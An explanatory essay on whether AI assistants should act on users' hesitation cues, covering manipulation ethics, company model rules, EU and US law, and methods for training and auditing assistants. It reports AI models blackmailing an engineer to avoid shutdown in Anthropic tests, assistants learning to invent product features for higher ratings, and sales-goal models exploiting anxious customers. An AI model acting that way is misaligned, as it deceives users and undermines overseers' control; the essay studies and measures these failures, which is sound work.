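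So an assistant that asks which plan the user would pick may get a different answer than one that asks how much extra they would pay for a lower deductible, and neither answer is necessarily the user's true preference. The neutral question in the earlier example isn't completely neutral either, because it directs the user's attention to two worries and leaves out others, such as which doctors each plan covers.

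Preferences can also change while someone is deciding. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, had 28 students rate job features and then choose between two offers, one with a better commute and office and the other with a better salary and vacation. By the time they chose, the students rated the features of their preferred job more favorably than before, and the weight they gave to its weak points had fallen from 5.7 to about 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8. Earlier experiments had found that most of this shift happens before the decision, so people aren't just justifying their choice afterward.

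The favorable ratings had faded a week later, and in a second experiment with 82 students they faded within 15 minutes. The weight given to the weak points had recovered only slightly after a week, to about 4.75. The studies were small and used imaginary jobs, but they suggest that people may feel most sure of a preference around the moment they commit to it.

An assistant that acts on a guess at that moment could make the guess come true. It might take the 40-second pause as a sign that the user is leaning toward plan B and send the reassurance. The extra $140 a month then matters less to the user, who enrolls and says they are happy with the choice. The company's log records a correct reading, but it doesn't show whether the user already preferred plan B or the assistant's message created that preference. A week later, the $140 may bother the user again, with most of a year left on the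 plan.

Carroll and colleagues mention asking people afterward whether they approve of a change. Waiting a week would make their answers more informative, because any temporary shift would have had time to fade. But the answers still wouldn't be conclusive, since the influence may also have changed the standards by which people judge it.

Defenders of deliberate influence reply that an assistant can't avoid shaping preferences. It has to mention one plan first, just as a surgeon has to describe an operation in terms of survival or death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes.

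The example shows that unavoidable influence doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it, but not that an assistant should order the plans at random. Jones acts against his rival, whereas an assistant might put the total cost in a bad year first because people tend to overlook it. One reasonable test is whether the assistant could tell the user why it presented the plans that way without spoiling the effect. The explanation "I put the yearly totals first because they are easy to miss" passes this test, but "I put plan B first because you seemed unsure" probably doesn't.

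Slovic quotes a proposal that people who survey the public's values should work like architects, who build something defensible, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. An assistant could take the architect's approach by asking about the same choice in two ways. Suppose the user picks plan B, which costs $140 a month more for a deductible $4,500 lower, but says the lower deductible is worth only $60 a month to them. The assistant can point out the mismatch. The user may then change either answer, and can see what the assistant is doing and why.

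### The failure to notice

An assistant that ignored every cue would avoid some of these wrongs but commit others. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, like recklessness. The opposite vice is failing to offer helpful advice, or failing to stop a friend from driving home drunk. If the insurance user typed "can I change this later", deleted it, and moved toward the button that commits them to a plan for a year, a person who saw this and said nothing would be letting them down.

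An assistant can often prevent the mistake without reading the draft, by telling every user that the choice is final for the year. This is usually better for serious and irreversible steps, since it also reaches people who show no doubt because they don't know there is a reason to. But people stop reading warnings when they see too many. An assistant that used cues to decide which users needed a fuller explanation could keep the rest of its warnings short.

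People who have difficulty stating what they want may gain the most from an assistant that reads cues. Someone writing in a second language may delete a question because they can't find the word for it. Someone with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, may know which plan they want but be unable to explain why. An assistant that responds only to finished requests is much less useful to them than to a fluent writer. A rule against reading any cue would protect the fluent writer's privacy, but it would also leave these users with less help.

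However, their ordinary pauses and deletions often look like doubt, so an assistant that acts on its guesses will also wrong them most often. It can use cues best by making it easier for them to speak, for example by offering a few possible questions to choose from, along with "none of these." Letting them decide whether to turn such help on would remove most of the privacy objection.

### Doctors, shop assistants and software

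Good doctors and shop assistants notice people's hesitation all the time, and few people object, partly because they can see who is watching. A patient who hesitates over a consent form, for example, can see the doctor watching. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places, which prevent people from seeing who is looking at them. She also argues that ten people each glancing at someone's shopping cart on different days is not equivalent to one party recording it every time.

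One important difference is that a shop assistant soon forgets most customers, while an AI assistant could keep a record of every pause from last year's enrollment and the sentence that ended it. The same records could also help it learn that a particular user always types slowly, so whether keeping them is acceptable depends on what the company uses them for and whether the user can delete them.

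Assistants also differ from human professionals in scale. A doctor who mistakes silence for agreement wrongs one patient at a time, and other doctors may not share the habit, but an assistant can make the same mistake with millions of people. Susser and colleagues also worry that digital platforms can adapt to each person's weaknesses while reaching huge numbers of people, which no human salesperson can do. But a company can also test an assistant on thousands of conversations, find a bad habit, and remove it everywhere at once, which no hospital can do with its doctors.

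Divided loyalty is the biggest problem with comparing AI assistants to human professionals. Doctors have duties to their patients and a centuries-old tradition of confidentiality. Even so, the philosopher Douglas MacLean, as reported by Slovic, warns that doctors help construct patients' preferences when they inform them and present their options. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes more conversation than the usual consent procedure. So even the example of doctors, the best human model, supports asking users about their hesitation more than it supports quietly adapting to it.

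A shop assistant on commission also has divided loyalties, but customers usually know this and discount the advice. An AI assistant can seem as impartial as a doctor while its maker profits from what the user buys. A user who doesn't know about the commission on plan B is relying on a false assumption about whose side the assistant is on, and even the neutral question becomes harder to trust.

The comparison with a doctor works reasonably well for an assistant that earns nothing from the user's choice, asks openly about doubts and doesn't keep the answers for other purposes. An assistant that earns a commission and keeps its records is more like a salesperson who has studied recordings of the customer's earlier visits and introduces himself as an independent adviser.

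## What company rules and laws say about inferring from cues

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on how their models should work out what users want. The rules mostly concern what users say and give little guidance on pauses, deleted text or tone of voice. European law restricts inferring emotions from typing rhythm, voices and faces, most strictly at work and in schools, but largely allows companies to infer indecision from a customer's words.

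### OpenAI's rules on using context

A model spec is a developer's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The Spec therefore describes the behavior OpenAI is aiming for, and only tests can show how the models behave.

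OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, which takes some inference. How far a cue can change the model's behavior depends on the authority OpenAI gives each rule. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule, and a user or developer can override some defaults only by saying so explicitly. The weakest rules, called guidelines, can be overridden without anyone mentioning them. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

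Cues can therefore change how the model writes, but they can't replace permission that a rule requires the user to give. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), which compares the October text with the August version, describes a rule that the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than their request implied. Enrolling someone in a health plan when they asked which one is better is surely such a side effect, so the insurance user's silence couldn't authorize it.

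The October revision also added a section called "Consider context carefully", about memories, earlier conversations, files and the results of the model's tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes its basic principle, that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should first weigh how useful the information is against the chance that it is out of date, that the model has misread it, or that the wrong person will see it. More specific rules limit what the model can conclude about a user:

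- It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred.
- It shouldn't turn a request made for one occasion into a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- Preferences it infers from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user first if the bank details have changed.
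- If the user asks how it used context, it should answer fully and accurately.

Suppose the insurance user picked the cheapest plan last year because they were between jobs. The model shouldn't conclude that they always want the cheapest plan. If they had said they always want low monthly bills, the model should remember this, because OpenAI also doesn't want users to have to repeat their preferences and corrections. If the model only guessed from their long pauses that they were short of money, it should treat the guess as uncertain and set it aside when they ask for the plan with the best hospital coverage.

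The line between statements and inferences matters because chatbots save a great deal without being asked. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's memory, most of which the AI had created without a request. Werdmuller's *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (2026), which appears to cite the same study, puts that share at 96% and reports that 52% of the memories contained "psychological insights" about the user. The figures don't show how many insights were wrong, but a mistaken one in memory can affect many later conversations, whereas a misread pause usually affects one reply.

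### Predicting a decision is different from having one

The OpenAI passage most relevant to hesitation, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), concerns human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI warns that a model can fail people by following their instructions only literally, but also that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The model can point out something the user may have overlooked, such as the chance that they will regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

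This is stricter than the expected-utility calculation described earlier, in which an assistant that was sure enough could act without asking. Suppose the assistant is justifiably 95% sure that the insurance user will settle on plan B. Under OpenAI's passage, it can explain the reasons for plan B and fill in a form that the user can close, but it can't treat the choice as made. It would still need to let users choose even if it could predict every choice perfectly.

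In another example from the October version, a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The assistant breaks the rules if it orders the cake without comment, which ignores the earlier request, or flatly refuses, which gives that request too much weight. The approved reply asks whether the user means this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. OpenAI also tells the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, so the assistant should ask once, briefly, and leave out nutritional advice.

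In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. This is one of the commitments OpenAI calls red lines, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. In March 2026, OpenAI also described a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. An assistant that favored plan B because of a commission would clearly break that commitment.

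However, many people will use OpenAI's models through another company's product. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The red line on manipulation applies to every deployment. But in the 2025 text, OpenAI made some other promises only for its own consumer products, including that personalization would never override anything stronger than a guideline. It encouraged outside developers to follow these promises but did not require them to. An insurer that builds a sales assistant on an OpenAI model therefore has more freedom to personalize it than the ChatGPT team does.

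### What changed, and what the examples leave open

OpenAI first published the Spec in May 2024, and the October 2026 text is its eighth version. In the 2025 text, OpenAI already told the model to look for the intent behind instructions and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In the October revision, it added the section on context and a principle about strengthening users' ability to understand, judge and act. It also removed most of the detailed rules on style, including the instructions to be warm and to speak briefly and conversationally in voice chats. OpenAI left many details of style, personality and interaction open so that users' preferences would decide them.

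Few users will state a preference about such things, so the model will often have to infer it. Someone who sends clipped messages may get clipped replies without either side mentioning it. This silent adaptation is usually harmless, since the user can see the result and object. But the user may write briefly because they are upset, or because they type with one hand.

The October version also moved the rule on side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now lift it, but only explicitly. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, although Claude Opus, which Mowshowitz consulted, judged that it made no practical difference. The change probably matters little for hesitation, because a pause is not an explicit instruction.

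Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers". Several considerations favor the same reply, so neither a reader nor a model can learn which should take priority when they conflict. The bill with changed bank details seems to have this problem. The payment is hard to reverse, the change is a common sign of fraud, and asking takes a few seconds, so the agent should ask under almost any set of rules. The lava cake example is somewhat better because an old instruction conflicts with a new one. But both rejected replies are extreme, and the approved one barely inconveniences the user.

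The case is harder when the question itself is a burden. Suppose the user has asked for dessert on each of the last five evenings, called it an exception every time, and was irritated by the question yesterday. Asking again would respect the original request, but saying nothing would respect what the user has shown they want this week. Or suppose the insurance user writes "plan A, final answer" after typing and deleting for three minutes. OpenAI's rules clearly don't let the assistant choose plan B for them, but it's unclear from the rules whether it should mention the $6,000 deductible again.

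### Anthropic's constitution and Google's guidelines

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In its constitution, published in January 2026, Askell and colleagues say they generally prefer cultivating good values to imposing strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

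Claude should also consider the goal behind the request. Someone who asks it to fix one bug wants the whole program to work, so it should point out other bugs it notices, but it shouldn't necessarily fix them. An assistant that compares two insurance plans could mention that the user's surgeon accepts only one of them, without changing the user's choice. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to do something that is theirs to decide, it can say so, but should then do it their way.

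In another of the constitution's examples, the cue is a user's remark that their boss will fire them if they don't fix some code. Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Askell and colleagues add that Claude's concern for users' wellbeing shouldn't become paternalistic or dishonest. This leaves much to judgment, since a user with an hour to save their job may want only the code. The constitution also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and OpenAI describes this danger in almost the same words.

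According to the constitution, if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test for manipulation can apply to any cue, so Anthropic doesn't have to list them all. It resembles the test suggested earlier, whether the assistant could explain how it presented the plans without spoiling the effect. Its weakness is that it depends on the model's own sense of what it could comfortably disclose, and training shaped that sense. Under the constitution, companies deploying Claude also can't have it manipulate users against their own interests, such as by creating false urgency, so an insurer couldn't instruct Claude to invent a midnight deadline.

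Askell and colleagues accept that firm rules are better in some cases, such as when mistakes are severe or when not having firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Pressing undecided customers looks like one of those cases, because a seller can always find some reason why this particular customer would benefit from a push. Judgment will work better than a rule for matching the length of a reply to a user's mood.

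Google has published less of this kind. In 2025, its guidelines for the Gemini app listed harmful outputs to avoid and set broad aims of following users' directions, adapting to their needs and safeguarding their experience. They didn't include rules about what Gemini could infer in order to adapt to users. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin mentions. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents and identifies eight open problems.

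### Timing, deletions and tone

The 2025 Model Spec mentioned timing in one place. When it is unclear whether a user is continuing an old subject or starting a new one, the model should consider common-sense cues, including "the amount of time between messages". A week's gap, for example, makes it more likely that the user has moved on. This is a sensible use of timing, since the model only has to decide which earlier messages still apply. The Spec gave no guidance on whether a 40-second gap means doubt.

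Deleted text doesn't fit OpenAI's distinction between what users said and what the model inferred. The insurance user typed "does the cheap one cover", so it isn't an inference, but they never sent it. A developer who wanted to use drafts could argue that the words are the user's own. OpenAI's section on context refers to contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. But the example KIberblick describes concerns disclosure to other people. A user has told the assistant that she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. With a deleted question, the problem arises earlier, as soon as the company receives the words.

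A model spec is poorly suited to that earlier problem because it governs what the model does with its input, while other people in the company decide what the app records and what reaches the model. A model that follows the Spec perfectly can still receive a note that the user paused, deleted a sentence and moved the cursor toward the exit. It can also give an honest but wrong answer about its use of context if the app chose the model's instructions based on a log the model never received.

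Tone gets the least attention. The stressed programmer in Anthropic's example states the problem in words. A voice assistant that receives audio directly could infer the same stress from a shaky voice, and the user would be much less aware of it. Neither company seems to have explained whether its model should treat the two cases alike.

### The European Union's AI Act

This section describes laws as they stood in early 2026, when several were under revision. Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI. One ban covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Distorting people's behavior can be either the objective or the effect,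 so the ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the distortion.

The requirement of significant harm leaves out a lot of ordinary sales pressure. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the insurance user that plan B's price will rise at midnight, and the user enrolls. They pay $1,680 more over the year and get a lower deductible in return. A court might well decide that this isn't significant harm. An older law, the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, deals with this case better. It bans falsely telling consumers that an offer will be available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision, and nobody has to prove that the consumer was worse off.

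A second ban in the Act covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with a requirement of significant harm. An assistant that pressured a person with aphasia, or someone in extreme poverty, could fall under it. The ban doesn't cover indecision, so it doesn't protect an ordinary buyer who can't make up their mind, even if the company built its assistant to find such buyers.

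The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools to inferences from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as the product of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The guidelines count how a person types as biometric, but not the content of what they write. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, biometric data must also make it possible to identify the person or confirm their identity. A record of typing rhythm could therefore be biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

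| What the system infers emotion from | Customer chat | Work or school |
|---|---|---|
| The words of a message | Outside the rules on emotion recognition | Outside the ban |
| Typing rhythm, voice or face | Allowed, but the company must tell people | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Time between messages | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because a message's arrival time reveals little about how a particular person types. A company could argue that the arrival time is an ordinary server record. A regulator could reply that collecting thousands of reply times to estimate someone's mood counts as processing data about their behavior.

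The Act also leaves unclear whether indecision counts as an emotion. Its preamble lists states such as happiness, embarrassment and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Its definition of an emotion recognition system covers systems that infer emotions or intentions, but the wording of the ban mentions only emotions. The ban covers a company's purchasing software if it infers from an employee's typing that they are anxious about choosing a supplier. If the software infers only that they haven't chosen yet, the employer could argue that the ban doesn't apply. Both inferences would probably come from the same measurements.

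For customers, the Act relies on disclosure. From August 2, 2026, a company that uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating, but not what it concluded about them. A user could read a notice that the service analyzes typing patterns and never learn that it had marked them as close to buying. The user would learn more under OpenAI's rule that the model should explain its use of context on request, if the model had the information.

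The Act also classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which means duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026 as well, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The proposal didn't weaken the bans on manipulation and on inferring emotions.

### Companion chatbots in the United States and China

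US states have concentrated on companion chatbots, and their laws require companies to notice some of what users feel. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and to refer those users to crisis services. Companies must also remind users, at least every three hours in a long conversation, that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a published protocol for handling users' suicidal thoughts and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break.

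Both laws exclude bots that serve only as customer service, so the insurance assistant would normally fall outside them. To count as a companion under New York's definition, a system must simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A general assistant with a memory would be moving toward that definition if it began asking users why they seemed hesitant.

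Washington State's HB 2225, a 2026 bill with an effective date of January 1, 2027, addresses how chatbots respond to one cue, a user's wish to end the conversation. If the user is a minor, the bill treats simulating distress, loneliness or guilt in response as a manipulative technique. This would cover some of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and his colleagues found on companion apps. It might not cover the "one more thing" hook, which kept people longest in their experiment, because that hook expresses no distress.

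China's internet regulator went furthest in its draft rules for human-like AI services, published in December 2025. Providers would have to be able to recognize a user's state and assess their emotions and how dependent they are on the service, while protecting their privacy. If they found extreme emotions or addiction, they would have to intervene. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers could not use signs of dependence to keep someone talking. Those offering emotional companionship would also have to stop promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or using a keyword.

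### Detecting distress without reading emotion

A company that operates in all these places can avoid much of the apparent conflict between laws that require it to detect distress and laws that forbid it to infer emotion by treating users' words separately from other cues. New York's law is about what users express, and the EU's ban doesn't cover inferences from the content of text. A school's tutoring assistant can respond when a pupil writes that they want to die, but it can't monitor the pupil's typing rhythm for signs of sadness unless the exception for medical or safety reasons applies. Under the Commission's guidelines, this exception is narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress.

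The rules still conflict somewhat over voice. A caller may say "I'm fine" in a tone that would alarm a human listener. A school or employer in the EU would have to rely on the exception to let its voice assistant detect this, and a cautious company would give its model only the transcript. China's draft could push the same company to analyze the audio, because it includes a broad duty to assess emotions.

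Error rates also limit what an assistant should do when it infers distress. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about one flag in eight would be right. That is accurate enough for showing a crisis line number, which most people can ignore, but not nearly accurate enough for calling someone's parents. The Chinese draft reserves contact with guardians for users who explicitly propose suicide or self-harm, which avoids the worst of this problem by relying on the user's own words.

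A company that analyzes voices to find callers in crisis will also learn which callers are only worried or unsure. The state laws described above don't specifically forbid it from using this information to recommend products. A duty to detect distress should therefore come with a limit on what else the company can do with the results.

### A draft set of rules

The rules below combine these documents and laws with the evidence in earlier sections. No company or legislature has adopted them in this form. Each rule comes with a case that is hard to settle.

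1. A cue can prompt a question, or an offer that is easy to ignore, but it can't settle what the user wants. For a person with aphasia, every question may be exhausting, and an assistant that keeps asking could be less useful to them than one that guesses. It could let them set how often it checks.

2. What a user says outranks what the assistant infers, and a new instruction normally outranks an old one. Suppose a user asks the assistant in January always to make them wait a day before moving their savings. In June they tell it to skip the wait. They wrote the first instruction for exactly this kind of moment. The assistant should probably remind them of it and ask whether they still want to go ahead, then do as they say. Someone who is being defrauded would also say yes.

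3. Indecision never justifies pressure. If enrollment really closes at midnight, the assistant should say so, along with what happens if the user misses it. A second reminder at eleven o'clock may still be a kindness. By the fourth, the assistant is nagging, even though every message is true, and no rule can fix the exact number for everyone.

4. When a user asks, the assistant says what it inferred about them and from which cues. Sometimes there will be nothing to report, because training on other people's edits taught the model to write short letters and it inferred nothing about this user. A plausible invented explanation would break the rule, so the assistant should admit that it doesn't know. The company should keep a record of which cues it passed to the model, so that someone can check the answer.

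5. Sensitive or irreversible steps need the user's explicit confirmation. Imagine that the insurance user asks the assistant to handle the enrollment and stops replying at ten to midnight, before confirming a plan. Under this rule the assistant does nothing, and the user may end up uninsured. It could have prevented this by asking earlier what to do if it couldn't reach them. If it didn't ask, the rule does real harm in this case, which is the price of not letting assistants treat silence as consent.

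6. The company doesn't collect text that a user deletes before sending, unless the user has switched on a feature that needs it. Someone might type that they want to die, delete it and ask about the weather. Software on the person's own device could respond by showing a crisis number without sending the words anywhere. But people would have to trust the company never to use the same software to find hesitant buyers, and some would rather not have it on their device at all.

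7. Inferences from cues expire when the conversation ends, unless the user agrees to keep them. This is hardest on people whose ordinary behavior looks like doubt, because the assistant would misread them afresh each time. A person who stutters could save a note in their own words, such as "I pause a lot when I speak". The assistant would then have what it needs without a history of their pauses, though they would have to disclose the stutter to get equal treatment.

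## How to train and audit assistants for the proper use of cues

A company that adopts a rule such as "indecision never justifies pressure" has to train its model to follow the rule, then check that it does. There is good evidence that teaching a model the reasons for a rule works better than only showing it good behavior, though none of that evidence concerns hesitation. Checking is harder, because the company can also use cues in parts of the product that don't involve the model.

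### From a written rule to a habit

The developer starts with example conversations. An example for the rule on pressure might show the insurance user's second message with two replies. In the acceptable reply, the assistant gives a conditional recommendation and asks about the user's doctors and drugs. In the unacceptable one, it says most people choose plan B and offers to begin enrollment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec's examples usually come in such pairs, often for hard prompts close to the line between following a rule and breaking it.

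A language model can then write thousands of variations. The developer can train the assistant to imitate the acceptable replies, or have it write its own replies and use a grader's scores as the reward. The grader, usually another language model, scores each reply against the rule.

Graders also make mistakes. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service assistants with a hidden sales goal and tested whether other models could tell ordinary sales talk from replies that use a customer's distress or lack of money as leverage. Models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Small models trained for this task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also had the customer's message.

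The researchers' own labels came from two language models, which were told what the company wanted to sell and judged replies sentence by sentence. When the two models agreed with each other and the human annotators did too, the models' label matched the humans' 96% of the time. This figure comes from a different mix of replies, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a developer should probably give the grader the company's instructions as well as the conversation.

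OpenAI lists several reasons why its models still fall short of the Spec. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the opposite of what it says, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. A model trained on the insurance example might stop saying "most people choose plan B" but still pressure a hesitant used-car buyer.

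At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways around this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehavior on the tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated the training replies with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed the instruction before training. With the best version of that instruction, misbehavior fell to about 3%. The assistant refused to misbehave in both sets of examples, so the improvement came from how it explained itself.

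An even more efficient set of examples put the user in the dilemma and had the assistant give advice. It matched the improvement from a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times its size. Reply quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to better fit its constitution, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests, gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

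A developer could use the same approach for hesitation. For example, a shop owner might ask whether to show a countdown timer to visitors who move toward the exit button. The assistant would explain why the timer exploits their doubt and suggest a clearer price table. A model that learned the reasons from many such conversations might apply them when it serves insurance customers itself. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it could be harder than preventing blackmail, because blackmail is easier to recognize than reminding a customer too often about a real deadline.

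Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods don't replace good rewards. They don't claim the methods would stop a model from learning to hack a reward that encourages hacking. If the insurance company rewards its assistant for enrollments in plan B, the assistant may learn to pressure users despite a well-explained rule against it.

### Rewards that don't pay for exploiting doubt

The simplest precaution is to give the assistant the same reward whether the user picks plan A, plan B or neither. But a reward based on users' satisfaction at the end of the chat can still favor false reassurance, because users don't yet know what they bought.

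Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried asking later. They trained small Llama models to advise shoppers who couldn't see some product features, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. Simulated shoppers rated one version immediately. They rated the other after choosing and learning whether the product met their requirement. The version trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then tested both versions in an experiment with 200 people:

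| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers kept or returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at end-of-chat ratings would have seen almost no difference. The method works because the simulated outcome depends on what the shopper bought, and the assistant can't improve that outcome by describing the product more favorably.

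For health insurance, the developer could simulate a year of medical bills before asking for the rating, and average the reward over many such simulations. In the earlier example, where bills of $1,000 and $6,000 were equally likely, plan B was cheaper on average but more expensive half the time, so a reward based on a single simulated year would penalize good advice in half of the cases. Real users' judgments a week or a few months later would be a useful check, though slow to collect.

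Later judgments are an incomplete basis for the reward. The shoppers could check whether the product met a fixed requirement, but someone who forms a preference while talking to the assistant has no such standard. An assistant could also pressure a user into a plan they end up happy with and still get a high score, so the reward needs to penalize the pressure itself.

Balancing several goals this way helps only partly. In the Meta experiment that trained a chatbot to attract hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% even with the smaller weight on hearts, and to 2.8% with the larger one. Han and colleagues could limit the problem by adjusting the weights, but they describe eliminating it as an open problem.

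A developer could also target the incentive directly by having the model answer each message twice, once with the cue and once without it. The grader would subtract points for any pressure that appeared only with the cue, but not for extra questions, so the assistant could still use the cue to help. This design appears to be untested. A model that pressured everyone equally would lose no points under it, so the general penalty for pressure would have to stay.

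Auditors should use scenarios that differ from those the developer trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas resembling the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Anthropic's later models, which were trained with the broader methods.

### A matched-pair test for the insurance assistant

A matched-pair test audits an assistant by comparing its behavior in two conversations that differ in only one cue. Jiang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the test needed for hesitation. They wrote 540 everyday choices between two options, in 12 fields including insurance. They asked each of 15 models for its recommendation 20 times without any sales goal, and kept the choices on which the model clearly favored one option. They then told the model to sell the other option. Customers' messages came in pairs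 that differed by one sentence. For example, the customer wrote in one message that they felt too anxious to think straight, and in the other that they felt calm enough to take their time.

A sales goal makes a model pushier with everyone, so the researchers compared two increases:

Targeting = (rise in exploitation when the goal is added, anxious customers) − (rise in exploitation when the goal is added, calm customers)

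To apply this to the insurance assistant, an auditor could write 100 versions of the conversation with different prices, ages and wordings. Each version would come in three pairs:

| Cue | Hesitant version | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | The user adds "I guess I'm still not sure" | The user adds "I think I'm ready now" |
| Delay note | A note tells the model that the user took 40 seconds to reply | The same note gives 4 seconds |
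| Deleted draft | A note says the user typed and deleted "does the cheap one cover" | The note gives a neutral fragment of the same length |

The controls need notes too, because otherwise the auditor couldn't separate the effect of hesitation from the effect of telling the model that the app is monitoring the user.

The auditor would run every conversation under two sets of company instructions, one neutral and one saying that the company wants users to choose plan B. The auditor would collect ten replies to each version, for 1,000 per condition and 12,000 in total. Graders who don't know the condition would record how many questions each reply asks, whether it presses the user to decide, and whether it recommends plan B, which has the higher monthly price.

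Another grader should read the user's message too, because the same sentence can be comforting in one conversation and exploitative in another. Jiang and colleagues showed this by replacing customers' sentences with their opposites while leaving the replies unchanged. On the 4,226 replies whose label changed, a detector that read only the reply did no better than chance, while one that read both was right 96% of the time.

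Suppose the hedge produces these invented rates of pressure:

| User's message | Neutral instructions | Instructions to sell plan B | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 3% | 16% | 13 points |
| Control | 2% | 9% | 7 points |

The assistant presses everyone more when it has plan B to sell, but the rise is 6 points larger for hesitant users. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √[(0.03 × 0.97 + 0.16 × 0.84 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 1,000] = 3.2 points

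The true difference is therefore probably between about 3 and 9 points. With 200 replies per condition, the margin would be 7 points, and the same result could be due to chance. Even 1,000 may be too few if replies to the same version resemble each other. The auditor can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole versions at random and recalculating the result, as Jiang and colleagues did with their scenarios.

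Three cues and three measures make nine comparisons. Even if the assistant treated everyone alike, there would be a 37% chance that at least one comparison crossed the usual 5% significance threshold, assuming the comparisons were independent. The auditor should name the main comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold.

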